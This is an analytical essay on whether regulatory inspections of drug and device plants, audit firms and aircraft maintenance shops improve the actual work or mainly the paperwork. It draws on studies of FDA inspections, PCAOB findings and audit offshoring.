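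Siemsen suggested that managers and a returning investigator become too familiar, so the plant relaxes its standards. He and his colleagues proposed that FDA never send an investigator to the same plant twice, or at least not twice in a row. They estimated that full rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total, and add $800,000 to FDA's travel costs. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports the same estimate, which works out at about $8,000 for each recall avoided. The estimate assumes that repeat visits cause the extra recalls.

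The increase in recalls may instead arise because FDA sends the same investigator back to plants it already considers risky. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* provides some evidence against this. Neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection outcome predicted how experienced its investigator would be with that site. Investigators had more experience with makers of devices that need FDA's strictest kind of approval, but the researchers controlled for this. The increase also appeared when they included only routine inspections, and when they adjusted for differences between individual investigators.

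The appendix offers little evidence that investigators are too lenient with plants they know. An investigator's experience with a plant had almost no measurable effect on the chance of an OAI outcome, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

Managers may learn what a particular investigator looks for. If she always asks for supplier records and seldom watches the assembly line, the plant can keep excellent supplier records and neglect the line. She could be as strict as ever and still find fewer of the problems that matter. This would explain why inspection outcomes stop predicting recalls even though they don't become more lenient. Researchers saw the same shift of effort among auditors who expected an inspection. However, Ball and colleagues did not measure where plants put their effort.

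Recall risk rose only when the same investigator made consecutive visits. When an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the risk was about 40% lower than after a first visit. Those investigators also knew the plant, which is evidence against the more favourable explanation that the extra recalls happened because returning investigators recognised dangerous products more easily and pushed companies to recall them.

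This contrast fits the idea that familiarity fades when another investigator inspects the plant. But it is odd that the risk fell so far below that of a first visit. Plants where the investigator changed may have differed in some way the model did not account for, perhaps because they were near larger FDA offices with more staff to send. The estimate is also based on a smaller group, since only 423 of the 1,570 repeat visits followed such a change.

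The appendix reproduces some real findings, many of which concern procedures and files. One company had not opened a corrective action record when it changed its rules for suppliers. Another had not updated its risk assessment with new safety information. A third had not properly shown that a test method worked. The first company could respond by filling in a form, but the third has to run the test and study the results.

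The outcomes of inspections by investigators new to a plant predicted recalls, even though many of the findings concerned records. Bad records therefore seem to be a useful warning of bad products. This doesn't show that improving records improves products, because a careless company may be careless with both, and a consultant can fix its records without changing its equipment.

### Ranbaxy and records made for inspectors

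A plant's records give little warning of problems if the plant falsifies them. In May 2013 Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, pleaded guilty to seven felonies related to falsifying quality data for generic drugs it sold in the United States. Before the plea, when FDA halted its reviews of Ranbaxy's new products over manufacturing concerns, European regulators and the World Health Organization had seen nothing wrong, according to Pink Sheet's *Enforcement on Steroids*.

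The FDA usually inspected American plants without warning but gave foreign ones weeks or months of notice. Eban (2019), a journalist who drew on roughly 20,000 internal FDA documents, describes the agency's attempt at surprise visits in India. In January 2014, investigators planned to arrive at a Ranbaxy plant on a Monday but came on Sunday morning because they suspected that the company already knew of the plan.

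Investigators found dozens of workers in the quality control laboratory backdating training forms, laboratory analyses and cleaning records to have them ready for the next day. A notebook listed everything the workers still had to forge. The investigators also found vials hidden at the back of drawers and a sample preparation room full of flies. The visit led to a warning letter and an embargo on the plant's drugs.

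This is an extreme case of people producing records of work they may never have done or seen. If the investigators had come on Monday, they might have found a complete set of files. At another Indian plant, investigators found perfect paperwork for sterility tests of the air, water and surfaces, but the samples did not exist.

These plants did not fit the prediction, drawn from Meyer and Rowan, that records would match the work more closely in drug manufacturing than in auditing. This is probably because regulators relied on the companies' own test results. Tablets can be tested, but that restrains a company only if someone outside it might test them.

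FDA uses the term "data integrity" for problems with records that are incomplete, inaccurate or not made at the time of the work. According to Rx-360's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2018), 15 of the 19 warning letters issued in 2015 after inspections of foreign drug plants cited data integrity. Ten of the 15 went to plants in India. No American plant received a warning letter citing data integrity. However, FDA was paying particular attention to India and China, so the counts do not measure how common the problem was in each country.

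Destroyed records are another sign of trouble. Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown* describes how investigators at Sun Pharma's plant in Mohali, India, pieced together torn, discarded documents and got staff to admit to parts of a cover-up. In response, FDA again invoked a 2013 order.

A data integrity finding may matter more than a finding about a dirty machine, even though it can look like a complaint about paperwork. If one test result is false, nobody can trust the other results from the same laboratory, and the company may have to retest every batch still on sale. A late signature on a genuine result is much less serious, and counting both problems as documentation findings would hide that difference.

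### Inspections without notice

Under the Indian programme that began in 2014, FDA investigators arrived with little or no notice, and embassy staff booked their travel to prevent leaks. The rate of OAI outcomes rose by almost 60%, according to Eban. Surprise is a good explanation, given what investigators saw at Ranbaxy. But FDA was also concentrating on Indian companies after Ranbaxy's guilty plea, and the people running the programme were determined to find fraud, so the lack of notice may not account for the whole increase. FDA ended the programme in July 2015 without explaining why.

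In March 2022, FDA began a more careful comparison in India and China between inspections with at most 72 hours' notice and inspections with at least eight weeks' notice. The GAO reports that FDA plans about 250 of each kind. By May 2024, FDA had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced.

Most of the lessons the GAO describes from the first phase in India are practical. Investigators twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One plant had gone out of business, and staff at another said they weren't ready for an inspection. By March 2026, FDA had completed about 62% of the planned visits (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*), but it had not announced whether surprise visits found more problems.

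The comparison could measure how much a plant can hide in eight weeks. If 30% of surprise visits and 15% of announced ones ended in OAI outcomes, then about half of the serious problems would disappear when companies had time to prepare. But some companies might have used that time to forge records and others to make real repairs. An investigator told Eban that Indian plants could "put up a building" in a weekend, which would be a real change to the plant.

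For safety, FDA sends two investigators on the unannounced visits, whereas most foreign inspections used to have only one. If the announced visits in the pilot still have one, the second investigator could account for some of the extra findings on unannounced visits. FDA would need to send the same number on both kinds of visit or adjust for the difference.

In May 2025, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants without waiting for the pilot to finish. It also promised clearer rules for investigators on refusing hotels and transport offered by the companies they inspect. The agency argued that American companies faced a stricter standard. It said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though foreign companies had time to prepare.

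FDA's later figures for drug plants differ from those in the May statement, which also covered food and other medical products. Its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 gives OAI rates of 21.6% in the United States, 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China. The report's catalogue included makers of medical gases for the first time. They account for half of the American drug sites, so the American rate may reflect many small gas suppliers more than conventional drug factories.

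China's low rate could mean that its plants make drugs well or that they prepare well for inspections. FDA had made few unannounced visits there by 2024, partly because of travel restrictions and visa difficulties. If the rate rises as unannounced visits become more common, preparation will seem the more likely explanation.

Unannounced visits may also change what companies do all year. A plant that expects eight weeks' notice can let its cleaning slip and catch up before the inspection, which it can't do if an inspector might arrive any day. Ivy Sweeney, an FDA inspection official, said in 2026 that the timing of the agency's visits had also become less predictable because it could no longer inspect every plant every two years. It remains unknown whether companies respond by keeping the plant in better condition or by keeping their files permanently ready.

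### Testing the drugs instead of the records

None of these studies clearly distinguishes better production from better paperwork. Anand's and Cuddy's teams relied on inspectors' judgements, and Wang's team measured the availability of drugs, not their quality. Ball and colleagues came closest, because a recall usually involves an actual product. But they showed only that some inspection outcomes predict recalls, not that a company's response to a finding prevents them.

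In a better study, researchers would buy drugs made at the same plants before and after an inspection, have an independent laboratory test them, and compare the change in results with the change at similar plants that had no inspection. In Scientific American, Roger Bate, who studies the drug market at the American Enterprise Institute, recommended testing Indian plants' products and conducting more unannounced inspections.

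FDA showed that such testing is practical when it obtained and tested samples of hard-to-manufacture drugs for *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US*. A plant's region was not a reliable guide to its quality, since American plants made some of the generic drugs about as consistently as Indian and other Asian plants, or slightly less consistently.

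The study used a measure called Ppk, which can reveal poor manufacturing even if every sample passes. It is the distance from the average test result to the nearer permitted limit, divided by three standard deviations. Suppose a tablet must contain between 90% and 110% of the dose on its label, and two plants both average 100%. If the standard deviation is 2 points at the first plant and 4 points at the second, their Ppks are 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, and 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.8.

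If the results are normally distributed, about one tablet in 80 from the second plant would fall outside the limits. A laboratory that tested ten tablets would probably find all of them within the limits, but the wider spread would still lower the plant's score. Researchers could therefore use the score to detect improvement after an inspection without waiting for a recall or a patient's complaint, and a company could not raise it by rewriting its files.

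## What inspected staff and inspectors say

Audit firms put more hours into an audit after a bad inspection, but the number of hours does not show whether auditors spent them testing accounts or writing memos. Auditors, inspectors and aircraft technicians can describe how they spend their time and what they worry about, which public records seldom show. They know much less about whether the quality of the work changed, because an auditor rarely learns what a skipped test would have found. Auditors would also like lighter inspections, and inspectors would like to believe that inspections work, so testimony from either group is most convincing when it goes against those interests.

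### Auditors on trial

*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews of auditors of various ranks and firms, conducted between 2012 and 2017. The auditors saw inspectors as prosecution, judge and jury at once. The paper describes inspection as a trial in which inspectors demand evidence, question the audit team and reach a verdict by criteria they control. A firm they find guilty goes through a kind of supervised probation.

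Auditors care so much about passing inspection that they work on how the audit will look. Westermann and colleagues describe "impression management" and practices they call "functionally stupid", a term from organisation studies for habits that discourage capable people from asking why they do something. Their examples are excessive documentation and less critical thinking as auditors tick boxes.

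Some auditors also thought that firms stressed the audit process over technical accounting, which now made it harder to be both a good auditor and a good accountant. For example, if a client applies the wrong accounting rule to its leases, a team could test every lease payment, record the tests perfectly and still approve incorrect accounts.

Inspectors judge risk by the PCAOB's standards, while auditors judge it by their own firm's methodology. An auditor can therefore complete every step in the firm's manual and still receive a finding, and the firm's easiest response is to add another step.

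The auditors still thought that inspections had improved audit quality. That is notable because they had compared the regulator to a prosecutor, although auditors also tend to think well of their own audits. Their complaints about documentation are harder to judge, because the records may be excessive or the auditors may resent having to write down reasoning that was thin to begin with. The sample is too small to show how common these practices are.

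*Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?*, a later statistical study, supports the auditors' view that they have come to worry more about regulators relative to lawsuits. This shift could affect what they pay attention to. Investors usually sue after losing money, so fear of a lawsuit gives an auditor a reason to care whether the accounts are right, whereas an inspector may criticise the audit file even if they are. A court would also read the file, so the difference is one of degree.

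The auditors reported stress beyond the usual pressure from budgets and fees, and some feared that the stress would make it harder to attract and keep talented people. Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, told the Earmark Podcast she had heard from firms that those with slightly more than 100 listed clients were trying to drop some to escape annual inspection. The firms she heard from had an interest in presenting annual inspections as a burden.

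British auditors have described what helps them do better work. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), found that auditors failed to challenge the client's managers effectively in more than 80% of the audits that needed more than minor improvements, and it commissioned a research agency to find out why. The agency held focus groups with 120 auditors and interviewed 21 partners at seven firms, according to the FRC's *Audit Firm Culture Report*. It chose the 120 at random from staff lists so that firms could not put forward their most loyal employees.

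These auditors said that heavy workloads left too little time for scepticism. The strongest encouragement to be sceptical came from other people, for instance when junior staff watched a partner challenge a client. A firm can't easily document that, so a regulator may give it less credit for having juniors sit in on difficult meetings than for introducing a new template.

### What inspectors see firms change

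*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* reports a survey of 170 inspectors from audit regulators in 20 countries, about 27% of those regulators' inspection staff. The researchers asked how often auditors responded in various ways to inspectors' feedback.

| Response by audit firms | Inspectors who see it "frequently" or "very frequently" |
|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Firm-wide training | 83% |
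| More testing or audit effort | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of managers' estimates | 64% |
| Changes to the quality review process | 62% |
| Removal of weaker partners from public company audits | 39% |
| Changes to partners' pay policies | 30% |

Inspectors have little reason to exaggerate the increase in documentation in the first row, because it invites the criticism that they mainly produce paperwork. But they also reported increases in testing. If the same people answered both questions, at least half saw frequent increases in both, since 86% and 64% add up to 150%, and at least 22% saw frequent increases in documentation but not in testing. Removing a partner also goes well beyond paperwork, because it changes who makes the judgements.

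The survey measured how often inspectors saw each response, but not how large the response was. It also relied on inspectors, who mostly know an audit from its file and may mistake better records for better work.

The researchers checked the answers against companies' discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit not yet received as cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for. The discretionary part is what a statistical model can't explain from the company's business, and unusually large amounts can be a sign that managers have manipulated profits. Inspections were associated with smaller discretionary accruals, and the association was stronger where inspectors reported more testing, more training, closer scrutiny of estimates and the removal of weak partners.

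It was also stronger where they reported more documentation, which counts against the idea that added records always lack substance. However, firms that document more may test more, and 20 countries are too few to reliably separate the effects of documentation and testing.

Inspectors also described how firms manipulate inspections. Only 8% thought auditors never "fix" closed files before an inspection, while 48% called it rare. A larger share, 33%, thought firms never improperly obtain confidential information about coming inspections, as KPMG did, and 48% called this rare. Inspections had a weaker effect on accruals where inspectors thought such leaks occurred. These answers are opinions about hidden behaviour, and inspectors who suspect tampering may have caught very little of it.

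When asked why auditors respond to inspections, 80% of inspectors agreed that auditors want to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74% agreed that they want to reduce the risk of fines and other enforcement. Publicity is an unusually strong motive in the United States. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the PCAOB as the only American regulator with inspection powers that must by law publish the results of each inspection, whereas audit regulators in most countries are not allowed to publish findings about individual firms. A firm that fears bad publicity has a reason to improve its audits, but just as strong a reason to do anything else that reduces the number of published findings.

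Fifty-seven percent of inspectors agreed that auditors who ignore feedback do so because they regard the mistake as a one-off. Many also agreed that auditors care more about keeping fees low than about raising quality.

The researchers acknowledged that people who choose to work for a regulator may be biased in its favour, but argued that inspectors have an advantage over auditors because they see many firms and audits, while an auditor may base an opinion on one unpleasant inspection. Inspectors can therefore better judge how widespread a response is, while auditors can better describe what the work felt like and whether anyone thought about the boxes they were ticking.

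### Calls to the national office

Large audit firms have a national office, a group of specialists who advise audit teams on difficult questions. For *Auditors’ National Office Consultations*, Sherwood, Minutti-Meza and Zimmerman (2024) read the consultation policies of the six largest American firms, interviewed 15 partners and other senior auditors, and analysed PCAOB data on 3,098 inspected audits from 2006 to 2018.

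In a formal consultation, the audit team sends the national office a memo setting out the facts. The two agree on a conclusion, and the office signs off on it in the work papers. Firms require formal consultation on listed topics and allow it on any other. Teams can also ask for informal advice, but firms forbid them to cite it in the work papers. An inspector who reads only the file will therefore miss informal advice, even if it changed the audit, while seeing formal consultations that made no difference.

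Thirteen of the 15 interviewees said consulting helped them get to the right answer. Twelve also valued it as protection, since the firm can't put all the blame on a partner who followed the national office's advice. Eight complained that the list of compulsory topics kept growing because of PCAOB feedback and that topics were rarely removed. Partners increasingly found the process formulaic, and some felt it took judgement away from the team. Even so, seven were positive overall and only two were negative. Sherwood and colleagues recruited the interviewees through personal and university connections, and seven of the 15 had worked in a national office or still did, which may have made the group friendlier to consultation than most auditors.

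Formal consultations took place in 73% of the inspected audits. National office staff recorded an average of 32 hours per audit, or 0.6% of total audit hours. Audits with more national office hours had fewer of the findings now called Part I.A deficiencies, but the clients were no less likely to restate their accounts.

On a favourable reading, the specialists improved the audits, perhaps by telling teams what evidence they still lacked, which the teams then obtained. Part I.A deficiencies concern missing evidence, so this kind of improvement should appear there first. It might not appear in restatements at all, since most clients' accounts would have been right anyway. Only about 8% of the audits in the sample preceded a restatement.

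A sceptical reader could say that the specialists improved only the audit file. A memo with a senior signature may persuade an inspector that the team's judgement was reasonable, even if the team ran no further tests. Interviewees said the sign-off helped them defend their position in inspections. This explanation would fit the data, which show fewer inspection findings but no change in the accounts.

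The result came from consultations about auditing rather than accounting. This leaves open whether the advice led to extra tests or to a better explanation of why the team needed none. The result is also weak. It was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and whether a team had consulted at all made no significant difference. Sherwood and colleagues called the connection between consultation and audit quality tenuous.

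The interviews offer slight evidence that some consultations change the work. Seven of the 15 interviewees said that the national office does not always give the answer the client wants, and a team that wanted only a signature would have little use for an unwelcome answer. Researchers could learn more by comparing the tests a team planned before a consultation with those it ran afterwards.

### What clients notice

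Auditors get much of their evidence from the client, so the client's staff see some of what changes after a bad inspection. Academics from four American universities surveyed and interviewed finance executives about internal controls, according to Accounting Today. The executives were satisfied with their auditors overall, but complained of excessive requests for documents about routine estimates, data processing and disclosures.

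Executives at audited companies also thought that auditors' requests for documentation depended on how well the audit firm was doing with the PCAOB. One executive, whose auditor had received worse inspection results than the other Big Four firms, saw its requests increase significantly. Another said that after a little pushback, auditors sometimes turned out to be asking because they feared having incomplete files if inspectors chose their audit. Some partners admitted that they agreed with the client but needed the documents for the PCAOB anyway.

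The partners' admission is the best evidence here that some records exist only for inspectors, though it comes second-hand from clients with their own reasons to complain. Executives have to answer the auditors' questions, and auditors are supposed to challenge the executives' own estimates. A request that a finance director finds pointless may be the first serious test of a number. Some executives said they had to do more detailed work as well as provide more detailed documents. DeFond and Lennox found that heavily criticised audit firms reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, so at least some of the extra requests probably uncovered problems.

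Regulators are listening to such complaints. The PCAOB's *Standards and Emerging Issues Advisory Group Meeting* (2026) reports one member's comment that what auditors ask for sometimes differs from what companies think they need. King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* quotes the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, as saying that a fresh look at the inspection programme could help avoid "unnecessary inspection findings". Auditors and their clients therefore have more reason than before to emphasise the burden. The interviews by Westermann and colleagues are less likely to reflect this, because they ended in 2017, but they describe an older and probably stricter inspection regime.

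### Aircraft technicians and the manual

Most testimony from auditors is about growing records. In aircraft maintenance, researchers have asked whether people did the work as the records imply. For *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations* (2000), McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues studied four companies that worked under European aviation rules. They asked technicians who had just finished a task, for example as they put the task card back in its rack, whether they had followed the procedure in the official maintenance manual. This gave the technicians little time to forget or tidy up the details.

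In 34% of the 286 questionnaires, technicians reported departing from the official procedure. The most common reasons were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker one (43%). Technicians who had consulted the manual but not followed it were more likely to say that the task card or the necessary steps were unclear, or that they had guessed or used trial and error. The true share may be higher, since admitting a departure could get a technician into trouble. In a separate survey at one of the companies, about half the staff expected a technician involved in a serious incident to have his licence suspended.

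Technicians and managers disagreed about what a signature meant. Some technicians said they signed to confirm that the aircraft was airworthy, not that they had followed each step. Managers believed technicians should follow procedures exactly, but often admitted there would be huge production delays if everyone did. An inspector who trusted the signed card would therefore be misled about how the technician did the job, but not necessarily about whether the aircraft was safe.

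Better auditing did not clearly bring the work closer to the manual. At two of the companies, auditors looked mainly at documents and facilities and did not watch anyone work. A third company had a large audit department that sometimes followed a job from start to finish, yet 37% of its technicians reported departing from the procedure. The four companies' figures ranged from 30% to 47%, and the differences were not statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues concluded that technicians shared a professional culture that was fairly independent of their employer.

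That culture may protect passengers when a manual is wrong or does not cover a problem. But if staff routinely depart from the manual, nobody outside the workshop can check whether the unofficial method is safe. McDonald and colleagues said they could not infer from their findings how safe any of the four companies was.

One company investigated incidents thoroughly and collected a great deal of information about human error, but had trouble using it to make changes. Its staff strongly believed that having this information exposed the company to criticism from regulators. A company in that position might investigate less, which would leave fewer signs of trouble in its files.

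The study is old, but other evidence is consistent with it. In a 1998 survey of Australian maintenance staff, Hobbs and Williamson (2000) found that procedural shortcuts were among the most frequent unsafe acts. Only 29% of those who received the survey returned it, so its 1,359 respondents may not be typical. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Safety Culture Survey 2010* (2010) acknowledges that regulatory audits focus on formal matters such as policies, procedures and records. Such audits would easily miss a technician's shortcut.

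### Form 483 as a verdict on a company

Robert Califf served two terms as FDA commissioner, and has also worked with drug and device companies and led clinical trials that the agency inspected. In *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483* (2026), he argues that a Form 483 should prompt a company to fix particular problems, but that people too often treat it as a measure of the company's overall quality.

The form is an early step in a longer process. Califf recalls that the FDA's inspection staff and its product specialists used to work in separate hierarchies. A company could wait months for the agency's final interpretation, and until then the investigator's report was the only available record. One investigator, or a small team, can't know everything about a complicated factory. Howard Sklamberg, a former FDA official, told Califf that the form exists because industry once lobbied for written notice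 of some violations at the end of an inspection.

If customers and investors read the form as a verdict, a company has a strong reason to avoid all observations, even useful ones. Califf describes companies' fear that a minor error could set off a chain of events that damages their finances and reputation. That fear could lead a plant to clean its machines properly or to have its staff rehearse answers to the investigator's questions.

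Califf's argument holds for the form alone, but inspection results do contain some information about quality. Ball and colleagues found that a medical device plant's inspection outcome predicted recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but they used the outcome of the whole inspection, not just a list of observations. Califf's post gives no figures on how often people misuse the form, and his years in both industry and government give him reasons to want a less adversarial process. One commenter on the post had seen companies become more willing to cut corners when they sensed the government easing off.

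The Center for Audit Quality has complained on behalf of audit firms about the same problem in auditing. Chairs of company audit committees, who help choose the auditor, told the PCAOB that they find trends in deficiencies particularly useful when comparing firms, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. So a firm can lose business over its deficiency rate, regardless of how well the rate reflects the quality of its audits.

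In *India's Unique Opportunity and Important Responsibility as the Pharmacy to the World*, Califf, then FDA commissioner, wrote that the agency often sees quality failures at firms that rely on periodic inspections to tell them what to correct. He wanted firms to find and fix problems even if no investigator came. He also reported that Indian executives had repeatedly told him profits on many essential generic drugs were too low to pay for better technology and staff.

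The complaint suits the FDA because it places responsibility on manufacturers at a time when the agency has trouble inspecting them often enough. But it also implies that findings do change the work at such firms, at least where the investigator looked. A firm that uses the FDA as its quality department will repair the machine the investigator listed and leave a similar fault elsewhere until the next visit. That would help explain why Anand and colleagues found that plants had worse inspection results the longer they had gone without an inspection.

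## Who does the added documentation work

Auditors, their clients and their inspectors broadly agree that findings lead to more records. Some critics of inspection also say that firms give the extra record-keeping to people who know little about the work, and that this makes the work worse. Any of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, a partner might write every new memo herself, or a clerk who knows little about the audit might file the memos without doing any harm.

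No published study appears to follow a finding from the inspector's comment to the extra record, the person who wrote it, and the quality of the next audit. The evidence for each claim comes from different audits, often from different countries.

### Findings and new templates

Most of the inspectors surveyed in 20 countries said they often saw firms respond to feedback with more documentation. The PCAOB's *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024) draws on interviews at the six largest American firms with 141 partners who lead audits and 15 people in senior management roles. Deficiency rates had risen since 2020, and PCAOB staff wanted to know whether the firms' culture had contributed.

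Four of the firms seemed to have put most of their investment in audit quality into standard templates and work papers. One of the six had let its teams document tests much as they liked before it began to centralise in 2023, and some of its interviewees thought this freedom had contributed to the rise in its inspection findings. Many interviewees found the new templates helpful, but some were tired of constant change, and the head of the audit practice thought the changes might do harm before they did any good.

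The claim that findings add records is therefore fairly well supported, although neither the survey nor the interviews measured how many hours the records take. Some of the growth has another cause, because offshoring can increase paperwork even if no inspector asks for it. For *Implementing shared service centres in Big 4 audit firms*, Aschauer and Quick (2024) interviewed 25 people, mostly partners, in seven European countries. A firm has to standardise a task before sending it to a shared service centre, and audit team members said that documents that don't fit the standard create extra work and documentation.

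### Where the extra work goes

Some of the added documentation work goes to senior people. Aobdia showed that after a serious finding, partners' hours rose by a larger percentage than total hours. Firms also send hard questions to the national office, whose specialists know the accounting rules very well but may know the client mainly from the audit team's memo.

Audit work is also moving to service centres. *Offshore Shared Services Center Usage by U.S. Big 4 Audit Engagement Teams* (Sherwood, 2025) found that nearly all Big Four audits use offshore centres and that the centres' share of audit hours has grown. According to the PCAOB, one firm wants all its American teams to send about 20% of their hours to its centre. Another firm's use grew by about 28% in 2023, to 84,000 hours, or 6% of its hours on listed companies and broker-dealers. Most of the European firms that Aschauer and Quick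 studied sent 3% to 6% of their hours, though a partner in Spain put the figure there at 20% to 25%.

These hours include some documentation work, such as completing compliance checklists and setting up new audit files by carrying last year's forward, both of which European centres do. Carrying files forward may produce the kind of prefilled work paper that made auditors worse at noticing changed risks. But the centres also test transactions, send confirmation letters and check clients' arithmetic. Someone in India who matches 50 invoices to payments has done that test herself, even if she has never spoken to the client. The total hours therefore overstate how much documentation firms assign to people who did none of the work being documented.

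The centres also handle some complex work. The PCAOB's *Observations From the Target Team's 2022 Inspections* (2023) covers 20 audits of newly listed companies, and 16 of those audits used service centres. Centre staff did some work in complex areas that required judgement. None of the four largest firms limited how risky the centres' work could be, but they did bar centre staff from being the final reviewer of a work paper.

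None of these figures separates hours that firms added because of a finding from hours they would have sent abroad anyway. Researchers with access to the PCAOB's data could compare the share of hours that teams send to service centres before and after a Part I.A deficiency, and make the same comparison for audits with clean results.

PCAOB staff found that some firms also have in-house compliance groups, separate from the audit teams, that test quality controls and the use of checklists and templates. The PCAOB did not report how large these groups are or whether they grew because of inspection findings.

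In drug manufacturing, a consultant or lawyer may write the reply to a Form 483. A good consultant may have seen the same failure at many other plants but know little about this one. FDA accepts this practice in its draft guidance, and sometimes encourages it, but the guidance doesn't show how often firms use it after a warning letter or how it affects the drugs.

### Cheap labour and scarce staff

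Firms had strong reasons to send work abroad even without pressure from inspectors. In 2012, Firstpost's *Offshoring more US audit work moves to India concerns rise* reported that many new accountants in India considered $10,000 a generous annual salary, while their American peers earned five times as much. A partner told Aschauer and Quick that many firms deny offshoring is all about costs, "but in reality, it is very much about costs." In the PCAOB's interviews, one person described pressure to get profit margins right, including specific targets for sending work overseas.

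Firms also send work abroad because they are short of staff. *Offshoring of Audit Work in Australia* found that large Australian firms did so mainly to save money and find staff while clients resisted higher fees. *Trends in outsourcing and offshoring*, from the accountants' institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), links shortages to a broader shift. Half the firms that responded had outsourced or offshored at least one service, and the hours firms sent abroad had risen by 86% in three years. These services included tax and payroll, which audit inspectors don't examine, so inspection can't be the main explanation for this shift.

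Inspection may still contribute to work moving abroad. If a finding leads a firm to add a form to every audit and clients won't pay more, the firm needs cheap labor to fill it in. A template introduced to satisfy inspectors also makes a task easier to send abroad. At one of the six American firms, interviewees said some staff avoided audits of listed companies because of long hours, poor staffing and the pressure of inspections, which would make a staff shortage worse. All three explanations are plausible, but the interviews don't show how much work moved for these reasons.

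The combined deficiency rate at the six firms fell from 34% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. This drop allows a rough test of whether findings lead firms to send work abroad. If they do, offshoring should grow more slowly as findings become rarer. If it keeps growing at the same pace, cost and staffing are better explanations.

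### Two studies of offshoring and audit quality

Sherwood used confidential data on individual audits to test whether those with a larger share of service centre hours had worse results. Audits that used the centres more took fewer hours in total and cost clients less, and he found no evidence that their quality was lower.

In the working paper *Launch of Public Accounting Offshoring and Financial Reporting Quality*, Kroeger (2024) reached a less comfortable conclusion about what happened when accounting firms began sending work to India. She used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among clients of a firm that launched offshoring with the change among other clients over the same period. Suppose restatements rise from 8% to 11% of clients at the launching firm and from 8% to 9% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the launch is then two percentage points. Kroeger made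 a separate comparison for each group of launches and combined the results, weighting the comparison clients to resemble those of the launching firms.

She found that restatements increased after a launch. Most of the increase was in revisions, smaller corrections that don't require a company to withdraw its earlier accounts. Clients' fees also rose, and the launching firms gained clients and local market share.

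| | Sherwood | Kroeger |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | How much each audit team uses the centres | Whether the accounting firm has begun offshoring |
| Quality | No evidence of a decline | More restatements |
| Fees | Lower with greater use | Higher after the launch |
| Main weakness | Teams may send away work from easier audits | Other changes may coincide with the launch |

Both results could be right. Kroeger herself describes the problem as initial lapses, and a partner told Aschauer and Quick that poor work from a centre mostly occurred in its first year. Setting up a centre is expensive, so fees could rise at first and fall once teams learn to use it.

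The two designs can also miss different kinds of harm. Partners decide what to send away, and if they send more from simple audits, those audits may turn out well despite some damage from offshoring. Sherwood's comparison would also miss harm that affects all of a firm's audits equally, which may happen if juniors who lose practice at basic tests move between teams that use the centres a lot and teams that use them little. Kroeger's design could detect such harm, but a firm that opens a centre may reorganise its teams or buy new software at the same time, which could also affect its audits. Rapid growth in clients could also have strained the auditors.

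For established centres at the Big Four, Sherwood's evidence is more direct than Kroeger's because he could see how much each team used the centres. The PCAOB's small review is consistent with Sherwood's evidence, as inspectors found no deficiencies in the use of service centres. Kroeger's result is a better warning for a firm about to open a centre. But neither Sherwood nor Kroeger separated documentation from testing, so their studies don't show what happens when staff with little context document other people's work.

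### Audits of foreign subsidiaries

If an American multinational has a factory in Brazil, the lead auditors may ask a Brazilian firm in their network to audit it. The Brazilian auditors may know the factory much better than the lead team, but know less about American requirements or the rest of the company.

*The Role of Engagement Characteristics in Internal Quality Reviews and PCAOB Inspections*, by Downey, Boland and Bedard, uses PCAOB data to compare audit firms' internal reviews with PCAOB inspections. Because reviewers do not choose audits at random, the researchers modelled each audit's chance of selection and allowed for it when they analysed the findings. The firms' internal reviewers found more deficiencies in audits with more non-American labour and lower profits, and at firms with fewer professionals. PCAOB inspectors found more deficiencies in audits with higher profits and longer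 client relationships.

The internal results suggest that teams had too few people or too little money, while the PCAOB's results suggest that some auditors didn't want to upset a valuable client. More hours or context wouldn't remove that incentive. The two programmes may also look for different things. A firm that relied on its internal reviews might therefore add staff to understaffed teams and overlook the profitable audits that worry the PCAOB.

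*The use and characteristics of foreign component auditors in U.S. multinational audits* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2020) linked some uses of foreign auditors to coordination problems and worse audit outcomes. These auditors do substantial work of their own, so these findings are only indirect evidence about people who produce or check records from a distance.

### How context gets lost

A service centre employee who notices something odd in an invoice often can't ask the client about it directly. At the firms the PCAOB visited, a member of the American team usually had to take part in any contact with the client. A question may therefore go from the centre to the audit team, then to the client and back. One European auditor recalled cases when the centre had found misstatements but had not communicated them properly. Another said Indian colleagues hesitated to admit when they had not understood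 a task.

One auditor in Germany told Aschauer and Quick that reworking tasks from an Indian centre took the team, on average, 25% as many hours as the centre had spent on them. Offshoring may still save money. Suppose a task takes 20 hours in either place, and an hour costs $50 at home and $10 in India. The task would cost $1,000 at home, compared with $200 in India plus $250 for five hours of rework at home. The firm would save $550, less the cost of explaining the task, so it may keep offshoring despite frequent rework.

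Splitting a task can also make people care less about it. *An exploration of offshoring in audit practice* (Downey, 2018) combined interviews with an experiment on work that offshore staff begin and local staff finish. It suggests that auditors perform worse when they complete only part of a task or think the task is unimportant, and that doing the whole task can offset the harm of thinking it unimportant.

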